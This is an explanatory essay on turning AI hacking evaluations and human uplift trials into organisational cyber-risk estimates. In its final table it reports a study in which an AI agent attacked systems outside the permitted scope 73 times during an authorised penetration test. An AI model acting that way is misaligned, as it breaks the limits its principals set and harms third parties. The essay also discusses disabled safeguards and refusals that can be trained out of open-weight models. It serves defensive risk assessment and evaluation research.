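# Using controlled experiments on language models to assess an organisation's cybersecurity risk

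## What the experiments measure and what a risk assessment needs

Controlled experiments on language models are one way to find out how much artificial intelligence helps people who attack computer systems. A researcher sets up a hacking task in an isolated environment, lets a model attempt it, alone or with a human user, and counts the successes. Developers run such tests before they release a model, and governments run them to track what models can do. Organisations that had no part in designing the tests also see the results, and want to know whether they are now more likely to be attacked.

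On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. The same day the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a news report by KBY Technologies on the NCSC's post, the NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. It also warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Security managers therefore have good reason to redo their risk assessments, but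 they still have no figure for how much their company's risk has changed.

### The three parts of a risk assessment

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The usual names for these three parts are hazard identification, frequency analysis and consequence analysis. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) applies them to language models. One of a wholesaler's answers might be that criminals encrypt its ordering system and demand a ransom, that this happens about once in twenty years, and that it costs two weeks of sales.

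Kaplan and Garrick distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. Similarly, a model that can break into networks is a hazard to every company, but the risk to each depends on what it has exposed to the internet, who wants to attack it and how fast it can recover.

To get a single figure, assessors multiply. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, gives the common short form: the probability of an undesired event per year times its consequences, in euros per year. Attacks often fail, so it helps to split the yearly probability into two factors:

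Expected annual loss = attack attempts per year × chance that one succeeds × loss when it does

A hypothetical firm that faces 40 serious attack attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of succeeding and causing a $500,000 loss, has an expected annual loss of 40 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $200,000.

The split matters because a model can change each factor separately. If a model doubles the chance of success to 2%, the firm's expected loss doubles. The loss also doubles if the chance stays at 1% but attacks become so cheap that criminals launch 80 instead of 40. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) further divides attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. It first estimates every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimates what a model adds.

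Kaplan and Garrick argue that multiplying probability by consequence gives only the average of the risk, and that the risk itself is the whole list of scenarios with their probabilities and damages. For example, a 50% yearly chance of losing $10,000 and a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of losing $50 million both average $5,000 a year, though the second loss may close the firm and the first is only a nuisance. A company that uses this formula should also keep the list of scenarios.

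The organisation should also expect to repeat the work. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), the US government's standard manual on the subject, describes the validity of any assessment as "bounded in time" because threats, systems and business functions change.

### What makes an experiment controlled

In a controlled experiment, the experimenter changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and compares the outcome with a baseline, such as the result without the model or with existing tools. For example, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on a fixed set of simulated company networks and varied the hints it received. The model scored 31.71% at the lowest hint level and 46.34% with more concrete hints. Because only the hints changed, they account for the difference, unless it arose by chance.

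Testers can easily fail to control for the software around the model. An agent is a language model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps towards a goal. It works through a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a test of six models, now several generations old, on ten simulated networks. No model completed a full attack on any network without an added toolkit called Incalmo, but models succeeded on nine of the ten with it. If one model is tested in a more capable harness than another, the difference in their scores may come mostly from the harnesses.

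A bare harness also tends to understate what an attacker could do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests in which Meta restricted the agent to two basic command shells. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that adversaries may well build a better harness than the tester did; if they do, the score is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what they could achieve.

Another condition to hold fixed is the model's safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and account checks its developer uses to try to stop it from helping attackers. AISI had them disabled for its December result. A test without safeguards measures what the model can do, while a test with them measures what a user of the public service would get out of it. Which test matters more to a company depends on the attacker. Anyone can download, run and modify the files of an open-weight model, so its user faces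 no account check and can train the refusals away. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach capability comparable to the December result during 2027, so the test without safeguards is more useful for planning.

Some evaluations use other models as the baseline. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) compares that model's scores with those of Amazon's earlier Nova Pro. Meta compared Code World Model with other open models, found it no better, and cited this to support a "moderate" level of risk. Such comparisons can help a developer decide about a release, but they don't show how much all these models together have added to what attackers could do before. A company needs to know this added capability, called uplift, which is how much better people or attacks do with a model than without it.

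### Four kinds of test

Researchers use four main kinds of test, and each is, roughly, more realistic and more expensive than the one before.

Question answering is the cheapest kind of experiment. The tester gives the model written questions about protocols, cryptography or malware and marks the answers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes one set of 44,823 multiple-choice and 3,087 short-answer questions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, consider such sets useful for early development and for tracking changes between versions, but doubt that they reflect an attacker's competence on their own. Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried to get closer to real use by writing 100 prompts as a working attacker might phrase them to an assistant. They found that the models mostly complied and answered with moderate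 accuracy.

A capture-the-flag task is a staged hacking puzzle in which the player must find a hidden string of text, the flag. A program can mark the answer because the string is either right or wrong. Test conditions vary a great deal. Amazon gave Nova Premier forty public tasks, each with a program file, a recording of network traffic or a web address, and counted those that the model solved in a single response. AISI allows up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per run on its harder tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Both testers report a "success rate", but the two figures are not directly comparable. AISI also notes that even expert-level tasks test specific skills in isolation.

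Real attackers have to use those skills in sequence. The attack chain is the series of steps an attacker must complete, from getting in to causing harm. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an agent can attempt a whole chain. In The Last Ones, an AISI range, the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. Its chain has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test on this range in which a standard agent with common security-testing tools makes five separate runs, each using up to 100 million tokens. The tester scores progress at nine milestones, which show where the agent got stuck as well as whether it finished.

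Most of the expense is in building the range. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, the range in the December result. Once it was built, the stronger model's solved runs cost a median of $168 each. The realism is also limited, because neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy has a security team that watches the network and responds.

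In trials with human participants, a person acts as the attacker. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one for the research organisation RAND, on a commission from AISI, and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They recruited 157 people at different skill levels, gave half of them access to AI models and set everyone the same kinds of hacking challenge. They assigned access at random, so on average the two groups should have differed only in their access to the models, and any difference in results beyond luck is uplift. The models' safeguards stayed on, and half of the people with AI access met at least one refusal.

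Such trials are slow, and this one ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues later gave the same challenges to agents, and model use cost less than $20 for the whole set (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The extra time and money make the human trial more realistic about the attacker, who can get tired, misread the model's advice or give up. The targets were no more realistic than those in other capture-the-flag tasks. To make the defence realistic, testers would need ranges with active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues expect these to be much more complex and expensive, with results that depend on how good the defenders are.

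For any kind of test, someone should check which parts of an attack it covers. The usual reference is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques real attackers use. It groups them under tactics, which are goals such as initial access (getting in) or lateral movement (spreading from one machine to the next). Jackson and colleagues recommend mapping tests onto it so that testers do not focus only on one class of threat, such as attacks on websites. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mapped their own 100 prompts this way. Twenty-three involved evading defences and none involved initial access or lateral movement, so a high score on the set would not be direct evidence that a model can help anyone get in.

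### From a success rate to a risk

The table sets the four kinds of test against the three terms of the formula.

| Kind of test | Attempts per year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Loss per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Nothing | Weak evidence: whether the model has knowledge that some steps require | Nothing |
| Capture-the-flag task | A hint: what it costs to get one step done | Success rate at one step | Nothing |
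| Cyber range | A hint: what it costs to complete an attack | Success rate for a whole chain on that network | Nothing |
| Trial with people | A hint: which skill levels could now attempt the attack | Uplift for people of a given skill | Nothing |

Even the figure in the middle column cannot go directly into the formula. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, the outcome of repeated trials, from probability, a degree of confidence. Three solved runs out of ten is a frequency for one model in one harness on one network. The formula requires the probability that the next attack on this particular company will succeed. How well the frequency estimates that probability depends on external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions in which it was obtained.

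The number of attempts depends on how many attackers there are and what they choose to do, and a test result can be a poor guide to both. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing attacks in 2023, even though ChatGPT had made fluent text almost free in November 2022. Another group's count fell sharply that spring, after a provider of free web domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda think writing the email was probably never the bottleneck step, the step in an attack chain that most limits how many attacks happen or succeed, though they allow that slow adoption could also explain the figures. Either way, a test of email writing in 2022 would have shown a large improvement, and an assessor who raised the estimated number of attempts by the same amount would have been badly wrong about 2023.

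To estimate the loss, a wholesaler has to work out from its own accounts and recovery plans how long it can trade without its ordering system, because no hacking test can measure this. There is little data on attackers, so Murray and colleagues rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical estimates, with ranges, from specialists. The manager who began with a news story about a model therefore has one measured number, a success rate on one task, and still has to find out how many attackers there are, what they will choose to do with the model, and how much a successful attack would cost.

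## Choosing a task that bears on the organisation's risk

A hacking test measures success at one task, so an organisation should choose a task where success would make a difference to it. If it measures a step that holds no attacker back, even a perfect score leaves its risk estimate where it was. The procedure has five parts, and most of the work comes before anyone runs a model:

1. Name the attacker, the target and the method. "Criminals encrypt our ordering system for ransom" is specific enough to work with, and "AI-enabled attacks" is not.
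2. Write out the attack chain, from getting in to causing harm.
3. Find the bottleneck step.
4. Choose a task that stands for that step, on systems like the organisation's own.
5. Write down, before the test, which result would change which estimate, and by how much.

The third part is the hardest. A step may hold attackers back because it often fails. Suppose an attack has three steps, and attackers who reach them succeed 20%, 80% and 90% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds in 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 14.4% of attempts. A model that made the last step certain would raise this only to 16%, while a model that made the first step certain would raise it to 72%. A step can also hold attackers back by taking so much time or money that they attempt fewer attacks.

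### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published the fullest method for finding which steps of an attack take the most time and effort. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced models are dangerous mainly because they could make those steps quick and easy. Finding an unknown software flaw, for instance, can take an expert months.

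Rodriguez and colleagues want to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks, which they compare to the way statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. To choose the attacks, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's files on past breaches. They favoured attacks that were common, did serious damage and had a stage where AI might help. This left seven kinds: phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files), malware such as ransomware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two ways of attacking websites, and exploiting flaws that nobody has yet reported. Because they chose partly by how much AI might help, the basket doesn't show how often a company will face each attack.

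Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the bottlenecks, partly by asking ten Google specialists in attack techniques what it would take to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. For each phase, the specialists estimated a range for the working days and money that a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI. A second expert reviewed or separately estimated every case. The researchers converted the days into dollars, using a salary of $500,000, and counted any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

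Weaponisation, or building the malicious tool or file, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. Installation, or securing a lasting foothold, accounted for 3%. Each share is the most a model could cut from the cost of an average attack by making that stage cheaper. If weaponisation became free, the average attack would cost 64% of what it did, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks (1 ÷ 0.64). If installation became free, the budget would pay for only 3% more attacks.

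These percentages may not apply to a given company, because Rodriguez and colleagues picked cases with exceptionally high impact, including several state espionage operations. A criminal gang that attacks a mid-sized firm may buy or reuse its tools, in which case weaponisation takes little time or money and another step is the bottleneck. The method transfers better than the percentages. A company can take a few attacks that resemble the one it fears and ask people who know how to carry them out where the time and money would go.

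Rodriguez and colleagues selected 50 capture-the-flag challenges that required the bottleneck skills. The challenges came from a private library owned by the testing company Pattern Labs, so models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. The researchers planned to measure how much easier a model makes each step of an attack: how long the step takes compared with a person or an existing tool, how often the model succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the work on many targets. However, the figures they published for the model they tested are success rates, so readers still have to judge how much easier an attack becomes.

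That model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. By skill, it solved 6 of 15 challenges in avoiding detection and identification, 3 of 10 in developing malware, 1 of 9 in gathering information and 1 of 16 in exploiting software flaws. It often got the syntax of commands wrong, or got stuck trying small variations of a failed approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

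These scores are now out of date. In the December 2026 test, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, although its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. The experts' cost estimates have probably held up better, since they describe attackers without AI, but they will eventually go out of date too. Once models make one step cheap, another becomes the largest remaining cost, and a company that keeps testing the step that used to cost the most will learn less each year.

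### The phishing case

Phishing is the standard cautionary example of researchers testing a step without first asking whether it is the bottleneck. They had good evidence that models could write the emails. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote targeted messages for more than 600 British Members of Parliament. It also covers a 2024 study of the emails an attacker sends to a first victim's colleagues, in which model-written emails worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

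Yet reported phishing did not jump in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a sharp fall after the free-domain provider Freenom closed, and its figures then stayed roughly stable. If Freenom's closure caused that fall, while nearly free text from language models caused no visible rise, then domains were probably scarcer than text. Lukošiūtė and Swanda add that writing is a small part of an operation that still needs infrastructure and expertise. Rodriguez and colleagues list the bottlenecks for phishing as gathering information about the target, creating the malicious attachment or link, and getting it to the victim.

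Researchers may also have been wrong about what makes a good scam email. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2012 argument by the security researcher Cormac Herley that some scammers write unconvincing emails on purpose. Sending a message costs almost nothing, but persuading a victim to pay takes hours of conversation, so the scammer wants replies only from the most gullible. Suppose a scammer has time for 100 conversations. If a polished email attracts many sceptics and only 1 in 100 people who reply will eventually pay, the scammer gets one payment. If a ridiculous email puts the sceptics off and 1 in 10 will pay, the scammer gets ten. A test that scored the two emails on how convincing they were would rank the polished one higher, even though it brings in fewer payments.

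Herley's point applies to scams that need a long conversation. A criminal who only needs one employee to type a password into a fake page benefits from being convincing. If conversation is what limits the scammer, a model that can hold hundreds of conversations at once could help a great deal, and holding those conversations would be a better task to test than writing the first email.

Phishing has since grown. Poireault (2026), in *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally*, reported that the email-security company Proofpoint was detecting 1.5 times as much phishing worldwide as a year earlier, and 4.5 times as much in Europe. It is hard to say how much of this growth is due to AI. Models might help criminals more in Europe, where they have to write in many languages, but one company's detections also depend on who its customers are and what its filters catch. Proofpoint's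 own researchers, in *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026), describe criminals' actual use of AI in email campaigns as "much sloppier" than the warnings suggested.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, between emails that models wrote using the targets' public social media posts and real emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's records. The paper classifies 3,937 of 6,000 randomly drawn real emails as spear phishing, meaning phishing aimed at a particular person or group. When language models scored both sets for personalisation, the real emails got 8.6% and the model-written ones 75–92%. These scores don't show whether anyone would have clicked. Still, the gap suggests that most criminals in the sample were not using models' existing ability to personalise emails, although some of the emails from 2023 onwards may have been written with AI.

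None of this shows that phishing is safe to ignore. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), considers it highly likely that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. Attackers may have been slow to adopt AI in 2023, or writing emails may not have been what limited phishing. Either could explain that year's quiet equally well. A test of email writing could not have told these explanations apart; that required examining the rest of the phishing operation.

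### Tasks from a catalogue and tasks from incidents

Few organisations will write their own hacking tasks, so most will choose from existing ones. Some task designers start from a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and others start from real attacks.

MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, took the first approach. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for tests of offensive hacking and three trial benchmarks. One consists of multiple-choice questions about attackers' techniques, and DeepSeek-R1 answered over 90% of them correctly. The researchers wrote that "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient" (quoted in SC Media, *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats*).

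They therefore also run models as agents in CyberLayer, a simulation of a real network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, a report on a 2025 conference talk, they record whether an agent succeeds, how well it performs, how it adapts and how visible its activity would be to defenders. Visibility matters to a company that relies on spotting intruders early, because an agent that gains control while setting off every alarm threatens it less than a slower, quieter one.

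Mapping tasks to ATT&CK exposes gaps in a set of tests and makes it easy to find a test for a technique that a company already worries about. But ATT&CK doesn't rank techniques by how much they hold attackers back, so a tester could cover every tactic evenly and still spend most of the effort on steps that attackers already find easy.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models, based its *CyScenarioBench* on real attacks. Its researchers extracted the decisions the attackers made and the constraints they faced, and turned these into attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions each step requires. They then built new simulated networks in which an agent has to find and follow such routes. Some networks have monitoring tools that react to the agent, or simulated employees who vary in how easily they can be fooled. In some scenarios, the agent has to find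 login details in a recorded meeting.

The design has three levels: a single task, a path of several steps, and a whole campaign with more than one possible route. Irregular reports that models often do well at separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. It concludes that single-task tests "underestimate operational risk", but the failures it describes suggest the opposite. If a model passes every task separately but cannot link them, its task scores overstate the danger it poses, at least when it works alone. A skilled person could link the tasks for it.

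Irregular keeps these realistic scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in training, but this also prevents a company from checking how closely they resemble its own network. Irregular acknowledges that simulations cannot fully reproduce real defences and human behaviour, and that its measures of how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse.

It makes sense for an organisation to use incidents to find what most limits attackers, then choose a task from the catalogue that tests it. If the main difficulty seems to be joining the steps of an attack together, testing a whole campaign is worth the extra expense. If one step is clearly the obstacle, testing only that step is cheaper to repeat and easier to interpret.

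### An attack chain for an invented company

An invented mid-sized wholesaler, for example, has one application open to the internet, through which customers place orders. Its managers worry about ransomware. They name the attacker as a moderately skilled criminal group, the target as the servers that run ordering and deliveries, and the method as encrypting those servers and demanding payment. The attack chain has four steps.

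| Step | What it mostly depends on at this company | How well a small lab test could stand for it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Flaws in its one application; stolen passwords | Poorly, unless the test uses a copy of that application |
| Gaining administrator rights | Common operating systems and how staff have set them up | Well |
| Reaching important servers | The layout of its own network | Only with a simulated network of several machines |
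| Doing damage before being stopped | How fast staff notice and respond; backups | Poorly, without defenders in the test |

The managers choose to test the second step, gaining administrator rights. An intruder who breaks in through the ordering application starts with only that application's permissions, which on this company's network are not enough to switch off security software or reach the important servers. The step also takes judgement, because the intruder has to work out which of many possible weaknesses a particular machine has. A moderately skilled group may well fail at this step, so a model could improve its chances.

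This step is also practical to test. The wholesaler uses the same operating systems as thousands of other firms, so a lab can imitate its machines without copying its whole network. Automated tools for finding such weaknesses already exist and provide a baseline. Success is easy to verify because a program can check whether the agent has done something only an administrator can do. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a similar check in a test on a simulated company network, where a step scores only if it meets a set condition, so an attempt alone earns no credit.

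One reason to doubt the choice is that Rodriguez and colleagues place this kind of technique in the delivery phase, which averaged only 8% of the cost of their thirteen attacks. Their estimates assume a capable Google expert, though, and a step that is easy for an expert can still defeat a less skilled criminal. The company's own evidence should count for more. If the last security consultant it hired to attack its systems gained administrator rights within minutes, this step is not what holds attackers back, and the managers should fix the weakness and test something else. The boundaries between steps are also partly a matter of convention. *Autonomous Adversary* treats gaining extra rights as part of spreading through a network, and a real intruder may have to do it again on each new machine.

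Before the test, the managers write down how they will use the result. It may change only their estimate of the chance that an intruder who has got in will gain administrator rights. They agree to raise this estimate by half the difference between the agent's success rate and the existing tool's. If the tool succeeds on 40% of the machines and the agent on 70%, they will raise it by 15 percentage points. They halve the difference as a rough allowance for real defenders, who might interrupt the attack. Others might prefer a third or two-thirds, but they should choose the fraction before the test, because afterwards it is too easy to blame an alarming score on an unrealistic lab or a reassuring one on a poor harness.

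If the agent does no better than the tool, the estimate stays the same, even if both succeed nine times out of ten, because attackers already have the tool and can keep using it. No result will change the managers' estimates of how many groups attack them, how easily those groups get in, or what a week without orders would cost.

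## Testing people with and without a model

Once an organisation has chosen a task, it can give the task to a model working alone or to people, some of whom have a model's help. Researchers usually run a test with people as a randomised trial, the design medical researchers use to test drugs.

### Building a trial

Researchers first decide whose uplift they want to measure. A model might help beginners a lot and experts hardly at all, and an average over both would hide this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, recommends measuring people's skill and experience with AI beforehand, then randomising separately within each skill level so that the groups with and without the model have a similar mix of skills. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had worked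 on such trials. One expected complete newcomers to AI to gain little from a model, though the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

Letting participants choose their own group would bias the comparison. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour competition in which 120 AI-assisted teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. The teams chose which category to register in. If stronger teams were more likely to choose AI, the AI-assisted group would have been ahead even without it, and adding more teams would not correct for that.

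The researchers must also decide what the control group, the people without the model, may use. Paskov and colleagues found that some trials allow only basic web search, while others allow human experts or other software, so "uplift" can mean different things. The right comparison for a company depends on its existing risk estimate. If the company estimated the chance of a successful attack from incidents in 2021, before attackers had useful chatbots, it needs a trial in which the control group has no AI. Some attackers in last year's incidents probably had models already, so a company that based its estimate on those incidents would count part of the uplift twice if it added the whole uplift over no AI. A trial comparing the new model with last year's would suit that company better.

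Keeping a control group away from AI is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines increasingly build AI into their results, and that participants may turn to commercial AI tools after hours. Either would tend to make the measured uplift too small. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and, after the trial, an amnesty in which participants can admit to cheating so that their data can be left out.

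If the people who cheated were mostly those who were stuck, excluding them leaves a stronger control group than the one chosen at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends keeping everyone in their original group for the main analysis, whatever they did, and adjusting for cheating only as a check.

Most trials also need a time limit, so a difference in speed can show up as a difference in success rate. Someone who needs nine hours for a task without a model and seven with it will fail an eight-hour trial without the model and pass with it, even though a criminal with a free weekend would succeed either way.

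Finally, the researchers choose what to measure. Whether people complete the whole attack is closest to what a company cares about, but it reveals little when almost nobody finishes. The stage each person reaches captures partial progress. The time people take to finish affects the cost of an attack, but researchers can measure it only for those who complete the attack.

The researchers should name their main outcome before the trial starts. A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A trial with three attacks, two skill levels and three outcomes allows 18 comparisons, so on average about one of them would be statistically significant even if the model had no effect.

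### The RAND trial

RAND's trial for AISI gave its 157 participants three complete attack chains, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants had eight hours, and those in the AI group could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the models as chatbots, so they had to describe the problem, read the advice and act on it themselves.

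Aguirre and colleagues found that uplift in completing the attacks was mostly not statistically significant at any skill level. On the two harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. These failures are weak evidence about whether the models helped, because a model could have taken every participant from the first step to the second-to-last without anyone completing the chain. They do suggest that people below expert level could not carry out such attacks in a day with a 2025 chatbot.

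On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. These groups were small. If the trial had split its participants evenly between two skill levels, each group would have had about 39 people, and 18 points would amount to seven of them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that testing whether two kinds of people gain differently takes about four times as many participants as testing whether people gain at all. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly describe the evidence for higher uplift among novices as limited.

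A company should also check how often the novices succeeded without the model. An 18-point rise from 2% to 20% would make their attacks ten times as likely to succeed, while the same rise from 60% to 78% would make them only 1.3 times as likely. The invented wholesaler has another reason not to base its estimate on the 18-point figure. The moderately skilled criminals it worries about probably resemble the technical participants more than the novices.

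The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the models gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, more than they improved performance at every later step. If that holds for criminals, models would affect the number of attempted attacks at least as much as the chance that each succeeds. People who would once have given up in the first hour might now become attackers, though not very skilled ones. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to keep patching known flaws and to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

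Another trial with novices points in the same direction. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, compared people who had model-written code with people who had only the internet, over 101 attempts at eight simple attack tasks. The 38 participants got an average of 0.88 of a step further with the code (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers calculated an effect for each task and then combined the eight effects.

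Che and colleagues also report that weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best ones. Some of this may be due to chance. If the researchers ranked people by their unaided attempts, the lowest-ranked would include some who had done worse than usual and would tend to improve on the next task whatever help they got.

### What refusals did to the participants

Half of RAND's AI users met a refusal, and 40% of those (a fifth of everyone with access) needed three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the refusals made people less efficient.

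It is harder to say how much uplift the refusals removed, because no group used the same models without safeguards. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not would be misleading, because people who get further into an attack have more reason to ask for dangerous help and so might meet more refusals. To measure the effect, researchers would need to randomly assign some participants to a third group that uses the same models without safeguards.

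A model's refusal rate can also change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model in a cybersecurity study began refusing far more often after an update, and that the team could no longer use the earlier version. If later participants use a version that refuses more than the one early participants used, the trial measures a mix of the two versions' effects. Researchers can avoid this if the developer agrees to keep one version available throughout.

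A company can best apply RAND's result to criminals who use public chatbots. The result may understate how much someone would gain from an equally capable open-weight model.

### The novices who finished faster

RAND also found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. The difference in speed was not statistically significant. Even a much larger trial would not have made it safe to conclude from the 2.2 figure that attackers can now work twice as fast.

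Random assignment made the two groups comparable as a whole, but the models could affect who finished. The finishers in the two groups may therefore have been different kinds of people.

Suppose each group contains four novices who would need 4, 6, 10 and 14 hours to finish without help. The model halves everyone's time, and the limit is eight hours. In the group without the model, two people finish, in 5 hours on average. In the other group, all four finish, in 2, 3, 5 and 7 hours, an average of 4.25. The model made everyone twice as fast, but the finishers look only 1.2 times faster with it because only the second average includes the two slower people.

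The comparison can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose instead that two people in each group know a method that takes them 6 hours whether or not they have a model. The other two can't finish without a model, but can finish in 1 hour by following its instructions. The finishers then average 6 hours without the model and 3.5 with it. They look 1.7 times faster, but the model helped two more people finish and didn't speed up anyone who could already do the task. An assessor who raised the chance of success because more people finished, and the number of attempts because attackers seemed faster, would count the same effect twice.

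Medical researchers have long had this problem. *The implications of outcome truncation in reproductive medicine RCTs* discusses fertility trials that compare birthweights, which exist only for participants who give birth. *Treatment estimands in clinical trials of patients hospitalised for COVID-19* gives a closer parallel, the number of days until a patient leaves hospital, which has no clear meaning for a patient who dies there. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* explains that the survivors in the two groups are no longer comparable if the treatment affects who survives and the same personal characteristics affect both survival and the outcome.

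One solution is to report the share of each whole group that had finished after each hour. In the first example, one of the four people without the model had finished after five hours, compared with three of the four with it. This measure includes everyone, even those who never finish, so the comparison is still between the randomly assigned groups. It also suits a risk assessment better, because a company wants to know how likely an attacker is to succeed before someone notices, which depends on both how fast attackers work and whether they can finish at all.

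### Experienced testers with an agent

A trial from November 2026 found much larger effects. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which a company authorises someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. They recruited 40 people with practical experience, 26 of whom had sustained or extensive experience. They paired the participants, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each of the 20 pairs a model. Matching helps in a small trial because it stops chance from putting most of the strongest people in one group.

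Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated company network, which had one outer zone facing the internet and three internal networks behind it. The AI group used the agent Claude Code with a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers chose this combination partly because it rarely interrupted authorised testing on safety grounds. The control group could not use any language model.

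The participants looked for any weaknesses they could demonstrate, and Yu and colleagues checked each claim against recordings and logs. Two experts then rated each distinct finding from 1 point (information with no proven impact) to 8 (complete control of a machine), and a third helped settle disagreements. A finding earned the same points whoever reported it. The researchers also ran the agent once without a person, using the same model, network and testing budget.

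| Outcome | People with the agent | People without a model | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness on an internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had both the higher score and more findings. Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided less than one time in a thousand. Skill still mattered a great deal, since the highest score, 158, went to someone without a model, and the best score in the AI group was 135.

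The third row matters most to a company, because an intruder has to get past the outer zone to do serious damage to most firms. People with the agent did so more than four times as often as people without a model. Of the 13 who succeeded with the agent, 12 used the same entry point, so fixing one weakness on this network would have stopped or delayed nearly all of them. Two people without a model got in through a network gateway, which nobody in the AI group managed to do. If models also lead different attackers to the same weaknesses on other networks, a company could learn a lot by running a popular agent against its own systems, and could then fix whatever the agent exploits first.

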